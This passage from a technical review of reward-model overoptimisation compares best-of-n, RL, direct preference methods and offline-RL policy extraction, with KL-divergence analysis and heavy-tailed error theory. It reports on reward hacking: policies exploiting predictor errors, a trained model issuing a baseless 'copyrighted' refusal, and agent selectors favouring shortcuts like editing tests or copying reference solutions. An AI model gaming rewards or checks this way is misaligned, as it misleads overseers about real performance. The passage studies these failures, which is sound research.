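On GSM8K, the correction removed most of the fall in accuracy. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar response regardless of the reward model's score worked better than combining familiarity with the score, so the gain there came more from replacing the predictor than from correcting it. The penalty seems to contain some information about quality, at least when familiar responses tend to be correct.

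Part of that information may concern format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The answer also lacked the required final line, which Yu and colleagues think probably made it look unfamiliar. Penalising unfamiliar answers helps on tests with a fixed answer format, but it could also reject an unusually good essay or proof.

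The choice of T mattered. When P learned to predict the output of a random network instead, the best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution and 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same experiment. Making P more accurate didn't help. A larger P with about half the prediction error reached 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a simpler one, probably because the larger P also predicted well on unusual responses. A developer therefore can't choose P by its training error, and needs some correct answers to check the choice.

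Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model. They represent each response as a list of numbers and assume that the reward model is wrong only in directions that have no effect on true value. This assumption excludes cases where the reward model overrates a familiar feature, such as a confident tone, even in typical responses. P would predict well on those responses, so the penalty would be small.

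They didn't test caution with reinforcement learning or input-gradient ascent. Either method would optimise the corrected score, which is itself a learned predictor. Either could favour responses that the reward model overrates and on which P happens to predict well, even if such responses rarely appear among 512 samples.

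## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared in language models

Comparing best-of-n with policy-gradient reinforcement learning can show the effect of changing the policy that generates answers. Best-of-n only picks among answers that the reference policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can produce a policy that often writes answers the reference policy would almost never write. If such answers were the main danger, reinforcement learning should give a lower true value than best-of-n at the same predicted score. The comparison can't show whether following the reward model's gradient is dangerous, because both methods use only the reward model's scores.

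### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers to varied instructions. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labelled as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train the smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

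They ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. They used PPO for reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. They then shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter predictor, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a predicted score of 0.23 and a true value of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a predicted score of 0.90 and a true value of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a predicted score of 0.95 and a true value of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated a wrong answer above the right one. The comparison of methods still holds, because the predictors were trained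 to imitate the gold model, but "true value" here is a cruder measure than human judgement.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the true value rose, peaked and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

- best-of-n: average true value = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: average true value = d(α − β log d)

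Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the predictor. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results of the 60,000-sample run well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

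d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd

The true value of best-of-n falls back to that of the reference policy at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, this happens at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

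This example uses illustrative coefficients chosen to reproduce the pattern that Gao and colleagues describe: α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a true value of 0.80. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a true value of about 0.89.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | True value, best-of-n | True value, reinforcement learning |
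|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 148 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect two kinds of error. Predicted scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so if α is lower than the slope of that rise, some of the gain in predicted score comes from noise even at the start. They attribute β mostly to errors outside the training distribution. Larger predictors had a smaller β under both methods, while α was nearly the same for all predictors under reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak is therefore very sensitive to the quality of the predictor. In the illustration, reducing β by a quarter raises the best-of-n peak by a third, but doubles the height of the reinforcement learning peak and moves it from 55 nats to about 400.

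The formula also gives an estimate of what a developer loses by keeping the dataset fixed. Suppose the developer divides reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers a distance of d/k and the total true value is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from fresh data is therefore βd log k. With the illustrative coefficients and d = 7.4, four rounds would add about 1.2 to the original 0.89. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

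### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert puts the difference at about ten times. Which method has the higher true value depends on the KL divergence at which they are compared. In the table above, best-of-n is higher at 4 nats and reinforcement learning is higher at 16. The difference in KL divergence therefore doesn't show that best-of-n is more efficient, or that reinforcement learning is safer because its true value declines later.

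The two methods also accumulate KL divergence differently. For best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A normal distribution shows how this can happen. If each update moves the mean by η and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, the KL divergence after m updates is

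(mη)² / (2σ²)

With η = σ = 0.1, that is 12.5 nats after 5 updates and 50 nats after 10.

Some of this divergence may have nothing to do with the score. The total splits exactly into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q_U ‖ p_U) + E[KL(q(y | U) ‖ p(y | U))]

Here q is the optimised distribution, p is the reference policy, and q_U and p_U are the distributions of their scores. The first part measures how much the scores have changed. The second measures how much the mix of outputs has changed among those with the same score. The second part is zero for best-of-n because it selects by score alone, but reinforcement learning can make it larger than zero. Suppose the reference policy makes 50 independent choices between equally good words, such as "big" and "large", and training happens to make it pick the same word every time for each choice. That adds 50 · log 2, or about 35 nats, to the second part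 without changing the score or the true value.

Training can easily cause such changes because it estimates each update from a limited number of samples, and noise in the estimate moves the generator in directions unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues make the same point about changes irrelevant to the reward, and add that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence works well for tracking optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

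Best-of-n doesn't change the mix of outputs at each reward-model score, so it and reinforcement learning can differ in true value at equal scores only if reinforcement learning changes that mix. Exponential reweighting also leaves the mix unchanged, which helps to explain why *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found such similar results for exponential reweighting and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can change the mix for better or worse, and the size of the KL divergence is not enough to determine which.

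### True value at the same predicted score

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true value against predicted score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher predicted score than best-of-n to reach the same true value, so it was exploiting the predictor somewhat more. Later, its true value reached a higher peak than best-of-n's.

The early gap supports the worry about changing the generator, but reinforcement learning's higher peak is evidence that it isn't always worse. The peak may be higher because best-of-n can't improve on the best answer in its sample, while training can gradually make very good answers common. The differences between the methods were small compared with the effect of optimising too far, which lowered true value under both.

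Two further results suggest that the predictor mattered more than some features of the optimisation. The first is that a larger policy did not exploit the predictor faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher true value than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and true value was almost the same.

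The other result concerns the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The researchers varied its strength, using a policy and a predictor with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the predicted score but not the true value, which widened the gap between them. The penalty's only effect on the true value was to make it level off sooner, as early stopping would. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows its movement away from the reference policy even without an explicit penalty.

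The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the two methods. The researchers mostly used default settings for PPO, and other settings might change its curve. Results on WebGPT, a question-answering task, looked similar to them, but they report measurements only for the instruction-following task. The gold model and the predictors belong to the same family of language models, so they may share errors that human judges would notice. An optimiser that exploited those errors would appear to do well.

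### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods avoid overoptimisation. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength κ:

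π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(U(y)/κ)

Solving this for the score gives U(y) = κ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can put the log ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the generator to fit the comparisons, using the generator itself as the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise wrong preferences in different ways, and tried seven values of κ with each. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

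All three methods showed overoptimisation, with win rates rising and then falling as the models moved further from the reference policy. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model's performance declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

These methods don't search for outputs that a separate reward model overrates, so something else must explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave the generator underconstrained. The loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability ratio compares with the rejected answer's. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 0.010 to 0.005 and that of the rejected answer from 0.010 to 0.001. The loss improves even though both answers have become less likely, and 0.014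 of probability has moved to answers that nobody compared, which could be good or bad.

Win rates at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only after the probabilities had dropped further. Correcting for length didn't remove this decline, although some models, especially the smaller ones, had learned to rely heavily on length. Among models of the same size, accuracy on comparisons had no clear relation to win rate.

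Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, which is the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. The win rates therefore gave little reason to prefer one formula to the other. *RePO* (2025), which introduced another direct method, found that the reinforcement learning formula still fitted with d replaced by the average margin between chosen and rejected answers. The formula seems flexible enough to describe many rises and falls, so a good fit is weak evidence about their cause.

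### Newer comparisons

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons for the best-of-n tests, which used up to 244 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured true value with another reward model, trained on data closer to the test questions. With the ordinary reward models, true value began to fall beyond about 3 nats, or roughly 54 samples. Under PPO, true value began to fall early in training while predicted scores kept rising. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning exploits reward models more than best-of-n does.

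Some of the PPO outputs were clearly unlike normal text. When prompted for a song's lyrics, one trained model generated a refusal on the grounds that they were "copyrighted" and then kept repeating the word. Best-of-n could select such an answer only if it was among the samples from the reference policy.

However, the comparison did not match the methods on predicted score, and "early in training" is hard to compare with a number of samples. The methods also used different generators. Best-of-n used Llama's publicly released instruction-following model, while PPO started from the base model after the researchers' own fine-tuning. The results also depended strongly on the reward model. Under PPO with Wang and colleagues' own reward model, GRAM, true value rose along with the predicted score. Even with the weakest reward model for which they report win rates, the PPO checkpoint they selected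 beat GPT-4's comparison answers 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% before training and 12.6% with GRAM.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not enough to ensure good results with reinforcement learning. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four or, for questions with several correct answers, score all of those above the wrong ones. Scores correlated strongly with results under best-of-n. They were also a useful guide for PPO, but a high-scoring reward model could still give poor results there if it came from a different family of language models than the generator.

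One possible reason is that PPO changes a single set of parameters that the generator uses for every prompt, whereas best-of-n treats each prompt separately. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this when they divided their test by subject. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on mathematics and the results on mathematics was 0.61 under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO. They suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO training. An error in the reward for casual conversation could then change how the generator answers mathematics questions, which can't happen with best-of-n.

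The methods also use the scores differently. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so doubling or compressing all the scores leaves its choice unchanged. In the policy-gradient formula, each score multiplies an update, so the size of the differences matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Suppose a perfectly accurate model gives three answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Best-of-n picks the best answer immediately, while a policy-gradient method that uses the raw scores gets only a weak signal. Poor results after a fixed amount of training may therefore reflect slow learning rather than exploitation of the reward model's errors.

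More recent studies of each method alone show that the pattern persists in new settings. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examined legal reasoning models trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. It reports that true value again rose and then fell, but that the models had switched to a different type of output, which the paper describes as strategic abstention, rather than simply losing ability. Best-of-n could make a similar switch only if the reference policy already abstained in some of its samples.

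*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested best-of-n on agents, which complete tasks over many steps. At each turn, a selector model chose among several possible actions. One risk was that the selector would favour shortcuts such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. A judge found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and none of the best-of-n settings differed significantly from its baseline, though the selector chose a shortcut on one ambiguous task. These results suggest that selection adds little cheating when the agent rarely proposes it, but they don't show what would happen if a developer trained the agent against the same selector.

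### An experiment that could settle the question

Of these comparisons, only the one by Gao and colleagues plots true value against predicted score for both methods, and it uses a gold model in place of people. A better test would use the same reward model and reference policy for both methods. Researchers would save many checkpoints during reinforcement learning and find the value of n that gives the same average predicted score as each checkpoint. People would then compare the two methods' answers to each prompt without knowing which method produced which answer.

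Matching only the overall average could hide differences between the methods, because one might score highly on a few prompts and the other moderately on all of them. The researchers should therefore match scores on each prompt as well. Soft best-of-n, one of the methods studied in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), would make this easier. It draws n answers and selects one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Changing how strongly it favours them adjusts the average score smoothly, whereas changing n moves it in jumps.

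The study would need a manageable amount of human judgement. If people preferred one method's answers 53% of the time, a standard test would need about 2,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Testing at five levels of predicted score would take about 11,000 comparisons, roughly a sixth of the number that Stiennon and colleagues released. Repeating the training with several reward models and random seeds would take more resources, but without repeats, a difference between the methods could come from one unusual run.

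Scoring answers with a separate reward model would be cheaper than having people rate them, but less reliable. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then optimised a generator against one model and scored the results with both. As with ensembles, this can't reveal errors that both models share, so people still need to rate at least some of the matched answers.

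The hardest part of comparing the two methods may be getting them to the same predicted score. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared them on writing code that draws pictures. It extrapolated its curves to estimate that best-of-n from an early checkpoint would need about a million candidates or more to match the benefit of further reinforcement learning within 1,000 training steps. Earlier work on mathematics had put the crossover at only 100 to 1,000 samples. On some tasks, therefore, researchers can match the methods only early in training, because best-of-n would need impractically many samples to match the most heavily optimised models.

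## Gradient and sampling compared on the same learned value function

The language-model experiments compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, neither of which uses the reward model's gradient. Robot control allows a comparison with methods that do. A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the force at each joint, so a developer can compute how a small change in the action would change its predicted value. Most experiments also run in simulation, where researchers can measure how well the chosen actions work.

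In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, which lists states, actions, rewards and the states that followed. Researchers use this record to fit a value function U(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in state s, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some γ just below 1. Like a reward model, U is a predictor, but it has to estimate the consequences of an action over the rest of the task.

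Training moves U(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common method, estimates a state's value b(s) from the recorded actions alone. It fits b to the upper part of their scores, for example by penalising b nine times as heavily for lying below a score as for lying above it. With that penalty, if half the recorded actions in a state score 0 and half score 1, b is 0.9, whereas the mean score is 0.5. This training doesn't use the policy, the rule that chooses actions, so researchers can train one value function and derive several policies from it.

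### Three ways of choosing actions

Weighted imitation trains a policy π to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those that the value function rates highly. It maximises

E_data[e^(α(U(s, a) − b(s))) · log π(a | s)]

where α sets how much the ratings matter. With α = 0 this is ordinary imitation.

The penalised gradient method maximises

E_data[U(s, μ(s)) + λ log π(a | s)]

where μ(s) is the policy's average action. The first term raises the predicted value, while the second keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Researchers call this a policy-gradient method too, but it differs from the kind used on language models. It changes the policy's parameters by working out how they move the action and how U changes with the action, so it does follow the predictor's slope.

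The sampling method trains an ordinary imitation model, draws N actions from it and takes the one with the highest U. This is best-of-N with the imitation model as the reference policy.

Suppose the recorded actions in some state are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, equally often, and the learned value is U(a) = a. Weighted imitation with a normal distribution sets its average action to a weighted average of the recorded ones, so it can't exceed 0.2. The best of 16 samples from a normal distribution fitted to the recorded actions is about 0.29 on average. The penalised gradient with λ = 2 and a standard deviation of 1 settles at 0.5, where the slope of U equals the slope of the penalty. The gradient method does best of the three if the true value keeps rising up to 0.5, but worst if the true value peaks at 0.2 and then falls.

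### Results that favour the penalised gradient

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared the three methods in eight simulated environments. They trained value functions in two ways for each environment, which gave 16 settings, and varied the amount of data for the value function and the policy separately. These are the average scores with IQL value functions, on each task's own scale:

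| Task | Weighted imitation | Penalised gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker, partly trained data | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Robot arm seen through a camera | 23 | 20 | 14 |

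Across the 16 settings, the penalised gradient matched or beat weighted imitation in 15. It beat sampling in 13, tied in two and lost only in the one-goal ant maze, 17 to 24. In one of the ties, every method scored zero. Its largest leads came on the two tasks with exploratory data, including 131 to 89 on the cheetah with a value function trained by SARSA, which predicts what happens if the recorded behaviour continues. The agents that produced those data were exploring, not trying to run fast, so good actions are probably rare under an imitation model of them. Even 64 samples, the most Park and colleagues tried, may include none.

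Their explanations are for the gradient method's lead over weighted imitation. Weighted imitation can't move beyond the range of the recorded actions, whereas the gradient method can follow the value function's gradient a little outside it. When α is large, weighted imitation also learns from only a few examples, since a recorded action with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2. This caused severe overfitting on a small ant-maze dataset. Finally, its weights are always positive, so a flexible policy can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, and end up as ordinary imitation. Only the limit on range also applies to sampling, and it applies less strictly, because an imitation model can produce actions that aren't in the data.

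These results don't support following the gradient without limit. Park and colleagues tuned λ separately for each setting and amount of data, using the true score. They tried λ = 0 only on the two tasks with exploratory data, which covers a wide variety of states and actions. In the any-goal ant maze, a moderate penalty did much better than a weak or strong one.

They also tried adding a gradient step at the moment of acting:

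a ← a + β∇U(s, a)

The gradient method keeps both the value function and the policy's parameters fixed. On many of the eight tasks, it did better than both the original policy and sampling, often by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat favoured the gradient method, because its β varied by task, from 0.0003 to 1, while sampling always used 16 candidates.

### The feedback loop between policy and value function

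Many offline methods train the policy and the value function together. The target for U(s, a) is then the reward plus γU(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′. If U overrates an unfamiliar action, the policy shifts towards it, and the overestimate enters the target for the previous state.

Suppose U overrates recorded actions by W, and the policy always finds actions that U overrates by a further 0.1. In the long run W = γ(W + 0.1), which gives W = 9.9 when γ = 0.99. The overestimate of 0.1 at each step has grown about a hundredfold, and no new experience corrects it because the dataset is fixed.

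In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) conclude from this argument that offline methods shouldn't train the policy against the value function. They train an imitation model, freeze it and use the value function only to choose among its samples. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly use sampling while the data are fixed, but they train a policy to maximise the value function once the agent can collect new data. They didn't base this design choice on a comparison.

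Lin and colleagues tested their approach on 30 tasks, five in each of six environments. With IQL value functions, selecting among actions sampled from the frozen imitation model had a mean success rate of 68.49%, compared with 47.89% for a policy trained with the value function's guidance. Sampling a single action from the imitation model succeeded about 14% of the time, so selection made a large difference.

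The feedback loop can't explain this improvement, though. IQL never uses the policy's actions in its targets, so the policy can't make the value function worse. A trained policy could still drift towards actions whose value IQL overestimates.

Lin and colleagues measured drift on one task, in which a simulated ant moves a ball. They reduced each action to two coordinates and drew a region meant to contain 95% of the imitation model's actions. The share of actions outside it was 6.8% for imitation, 31.3% for weighted regression (imitation that reweights recorded actions) and 16.8% for the penalised gradient. Both methods that train against the value function drifted more than imitation, but the penalised gradient, which follows the function's slope, drifted much less than weighted regression, which is evidence against the slope being the main cause of drift.

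The figures are weak evidence of harm, because an action can lie outside the region and still be good. Weighted regression is designed to favour a few highly rated recorded actions, and some of those may belong to the rarest 5%. The ranking of the two methods could also change with different settings. In another test, with conservative training of the value function, a penalty of 2 kept the most actions inside the region, but a penalty of 10 gave the highest success.

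### Success as the number of candidates grows

Selection has its own form of overoptimisation. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on a puzzle task and a two-cube task. The puzzle columns use IQL value functions, and the last column uses a transitive value function, which estimates the value of a long path from the values of its parts.

| Candidates | Puzzle, trained policy | Puzzle, frozen imitation | Cubes, IQL, frozen imitation | Cubes, transitive, frozen imitation |
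|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 69.3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 64.4 | 77.1 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 69.3 | 18.7 |
| 16 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 11.7 |
| 32 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 62.4 | 11.2 |

On the cube task, success peaked at four candidates with both value functions. With the transitive value function, increasing the number of candidates from four to 32 cut successes by more than half. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include unusual actions, which the value function tends to overrate. A frozen imitation model therefore makes such actions rarer but doesn't remove them.

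The peak comes much earlier than in most language-model experiments, perhaps because the agent selects among candidates at every step. Suppose that once in 1,000 samples the imitation model produces a ruinous action that the value function overrates, and that the task takes 200 steps. The chance of choosing such an action at least once is 18% with one candidate per step, 55% with four and 99.8% with 32. KL divergence also accumulates over the steps. Best-of-4 adds at most 0.64 nats per step, or about 127 nats over the whole task.

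### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in what they compared. Lin and colleagues' headline figures compare one action from the trained policy with the best of several from the imitation model. When they also used the value function to select among samples from the trained policy, that policy's success on the puzzle rose from 32.0% to as much as 71.6%, compared with 78.2% for the frozen imitation model. Selection alone therefore accounts for about 40 points of the original 46-point gap, and the remainder is similar in size to the variation between runs. The frozen policy still appeared to do better with eight or more candidates, which is consistent with the idea that training and selection together exploit the value function more than selection alone.

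They also don't say how the IQL baseline trained its policy. IQL normally uses weighted imitation. If this baseline did too, the result hardly conflicts with Park and colleagues' finding that sampling beat weighted imitation in nine of 16 settings, including every ant-maze setting in which any method scored above zero.

With the transitive value function, mean success was about 51% for a policy trained on the function's gradient and 57% for sampling. More than half of that gain came from the puzzle environment, and two of the six environments showed no gain. The number of candidates was also tuned for each task by true success, while the trained policies used the same settings for every task in an environment. On four of the 30 tasks, the best number of candidates with IQL was one, so using the value function to choose among more candidates only lowered success.

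The type of policy probably matters as well. Park and colleagues used normal distributions, which spread around a single average action. If the data contain equally many swerves to the left and right of an obstacle, a normal distribution centres on driving straight into it. Lin and colleagues used flow models, which turn random noise into an action over several steps and can produce left and right swerves with little in between. This helps sampling because more of the candidates are sensible. Gradient training may work less well with flow models, because tracing the slope back through all the steps takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

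The tasks differ too, and the gradient's biggest leads in Park and colleagues' study came from exploratory data, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. The most similar environments in the two studies are the large ant mazes with varying goals, where the results are close. With IQL, the gradient and sampling tied at 58 in Park and colleagues' study, and the trained policy scored 31% and sampling 34% in Lin and colleagues' study.

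Lin and colleagues all list an affiliation with Simplexity Robotics, a company, and two also list a university. The team presents its approach as an efficient way to adapt large robot policies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Gradient guidance of a frozen imitation model

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, removed several of these differences. They used the same IQL value function for every method and steered a frozen flow model either by gradient or by best-of-N. Their main comparison covered 20 simulated manipulation tasks, with ten runs of each.

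Their method, QGF, intervenes while the flow model turns noise into an action. Let a_t be the unfinished action at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, and let v be the direction in which the model would move it. Each step of length δ first estimates the finished action, then adds the value function's slope at that estimate:

â = a_t + (1 − t)v

a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ(v + w∇U(s, â))

where w sets the strength of the guidance. An older method takes the slope at a_t itself, which is partly noise and unlike anything in the value function's training data.

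QGF did better than best-of-4, while best-of-16 roughly matched QGF or did slightly better. QGF and best-of-N reached similar predicted values. The older method reached higher predicted values than either but performed poorly, and its actions were further from the recorded ones than those of any other gradient method in the comparison. The harm therefore came from measuring the gradient at unfamiliar inputs and ending at unfamiliar actions, not from following the gradient itself.

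This is the closest the control experiments come to Garrabrant's test, but the predicted values are averages over many tasks, not matched action by action. The older method also beat QGF on the easiest task in a separate, harder set. Zhou and colleagues were testing their own method and tuned its strength by true success on some of the test tasks. Two of them, Kevin Frans and Sergey Levine, also worked on Park and colleagues' study, so the two results in favour of gradients aren't fully independent.

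### Separating the explanations

One experiment could vary the suspected causes separately. Researchers would train a single IQL value function for each dataset, then train both normal-distribution and flow policies by imitation, weighted imitation and the penalised gradient. They would draw 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates from every policy and keep the one with the highest value under that function. If selection explains Lin and colleagues' result, the trained policies should catch up when given the same number of candidates. If the type of policy explains it, the ranking should differ between normal-distribution and flow policies. Using both exploratory and task-directed data would test the effect of the dataset. Researchers should try the same number of settings for every method and tune them on tasks outside the test.

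Repeating the experiment with a value function whose targets use the policy's own actions would test the feedback loop. If the loop occurs, policies trained against this value function should fall further behind sampling than they did with IQL.

A simulator also lets researchers compare single actions with equal predicted values. They can reset the simulator to the same state, try each method's chosen action, let the imitation model act from then on and record the total reward. A SARSA value function would suit this test, because the imitation model roughly continues the recorded behaviour.

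## Whether a KL limit keeps the optimiser near the data

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise KL divergence from the reference policy, or stop training when the divergence reaches some limit. They hope the reward model is accurate on outputs close to the reference policy. But KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a policy can have a low divergence and still often produce an output that the reference policy almost never writes.

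### Two policies with the same KL divergence

As noted earlier, best-of-n selects any output with at most n times its original probability. The same limit holds for any set A of outputs, because at least one of the n draws must land in A. If a single draw lands there with probability p, then

P(best-of-n returns an output in A) ≤ n · p

This holds for any predictor, however wrong.

A KL limit allows much more. The cheapest way to raise the probability of A from p to a is to scale up everything in A by one factor and scale down everything else by another. The KL divergence is then

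a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

Suppose a fault appears in one in a billion of the reference policy's outputs. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from that policy and produces the fault at most one time in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence can produce it about 31.5% of the time. If the fault were a billion times rarer under the reference policy, this figure would only fall to about 15%, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the fault's probability under that policy.

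Best-of-1,000 multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1,000, so the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds 6.9, about one nat above its average of 5.9. The other policy has the same average, but its logarithm is 19.6 for the fault and about −0.4 for everything else.

Whether KL-penalised training would favour such a policy depends on the scores. With a penalty of strength κ, the ideal policy again weights each output by e^(U/κ). Suppose κ = 0.1 and every ordinary output scores 0. If the fault scores 1, it makes up about two in 100,000 of the ideal policy's outputs. At a score of 2 it makes up 33%, and at 3 it makes up 99.99%. A penalty that seems safe can therefore fail completely if the predictor overrates the fault by a little more than expected.

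### Heavy-tailed errors

How much score an optimiser can gain per nat depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error W heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(W > x) → ∞ as x grows

Large errors then become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

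Their main theorem concerns predictors whose scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite mean. For any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To prove it, they raise the probability of a score above t to c/t and scale down the rest. The average score rises by about c or more, because the favoured outputs all score above t. The KL divergence is at most about

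(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t increases.

For example, let the score U satisfy P(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average score by about 15 and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above one million to one in 100,000 increases the average by the same amount but adds only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(U > x) = e^(−x), each change would increase the average by about 10 and add about 10 nats, so moving to rarer outputs would not reduce the KL divergence.

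If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can't raise it much. If the error W is heavy-tailed, such a policy can still get an enormous score while its true value is no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning only that the optimisation doesn't raise the true value. This result doesn't assume that V and W are independent.

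The reassuring results assume that V and W are independent. In that case, e^(U/κ) splits into e^(V/κ) times e^(W/κ), and the ideal policy's true values are the same as if it had optimised V alone. With a normal V, the average true value rises by Var(V)/κ, whatever the size of the errors. The errors only add to the KL divergence, and account for half of it if V and W have equal variances. Weakening the penalty then raises the true value without limit. The argument requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as normal ones do.

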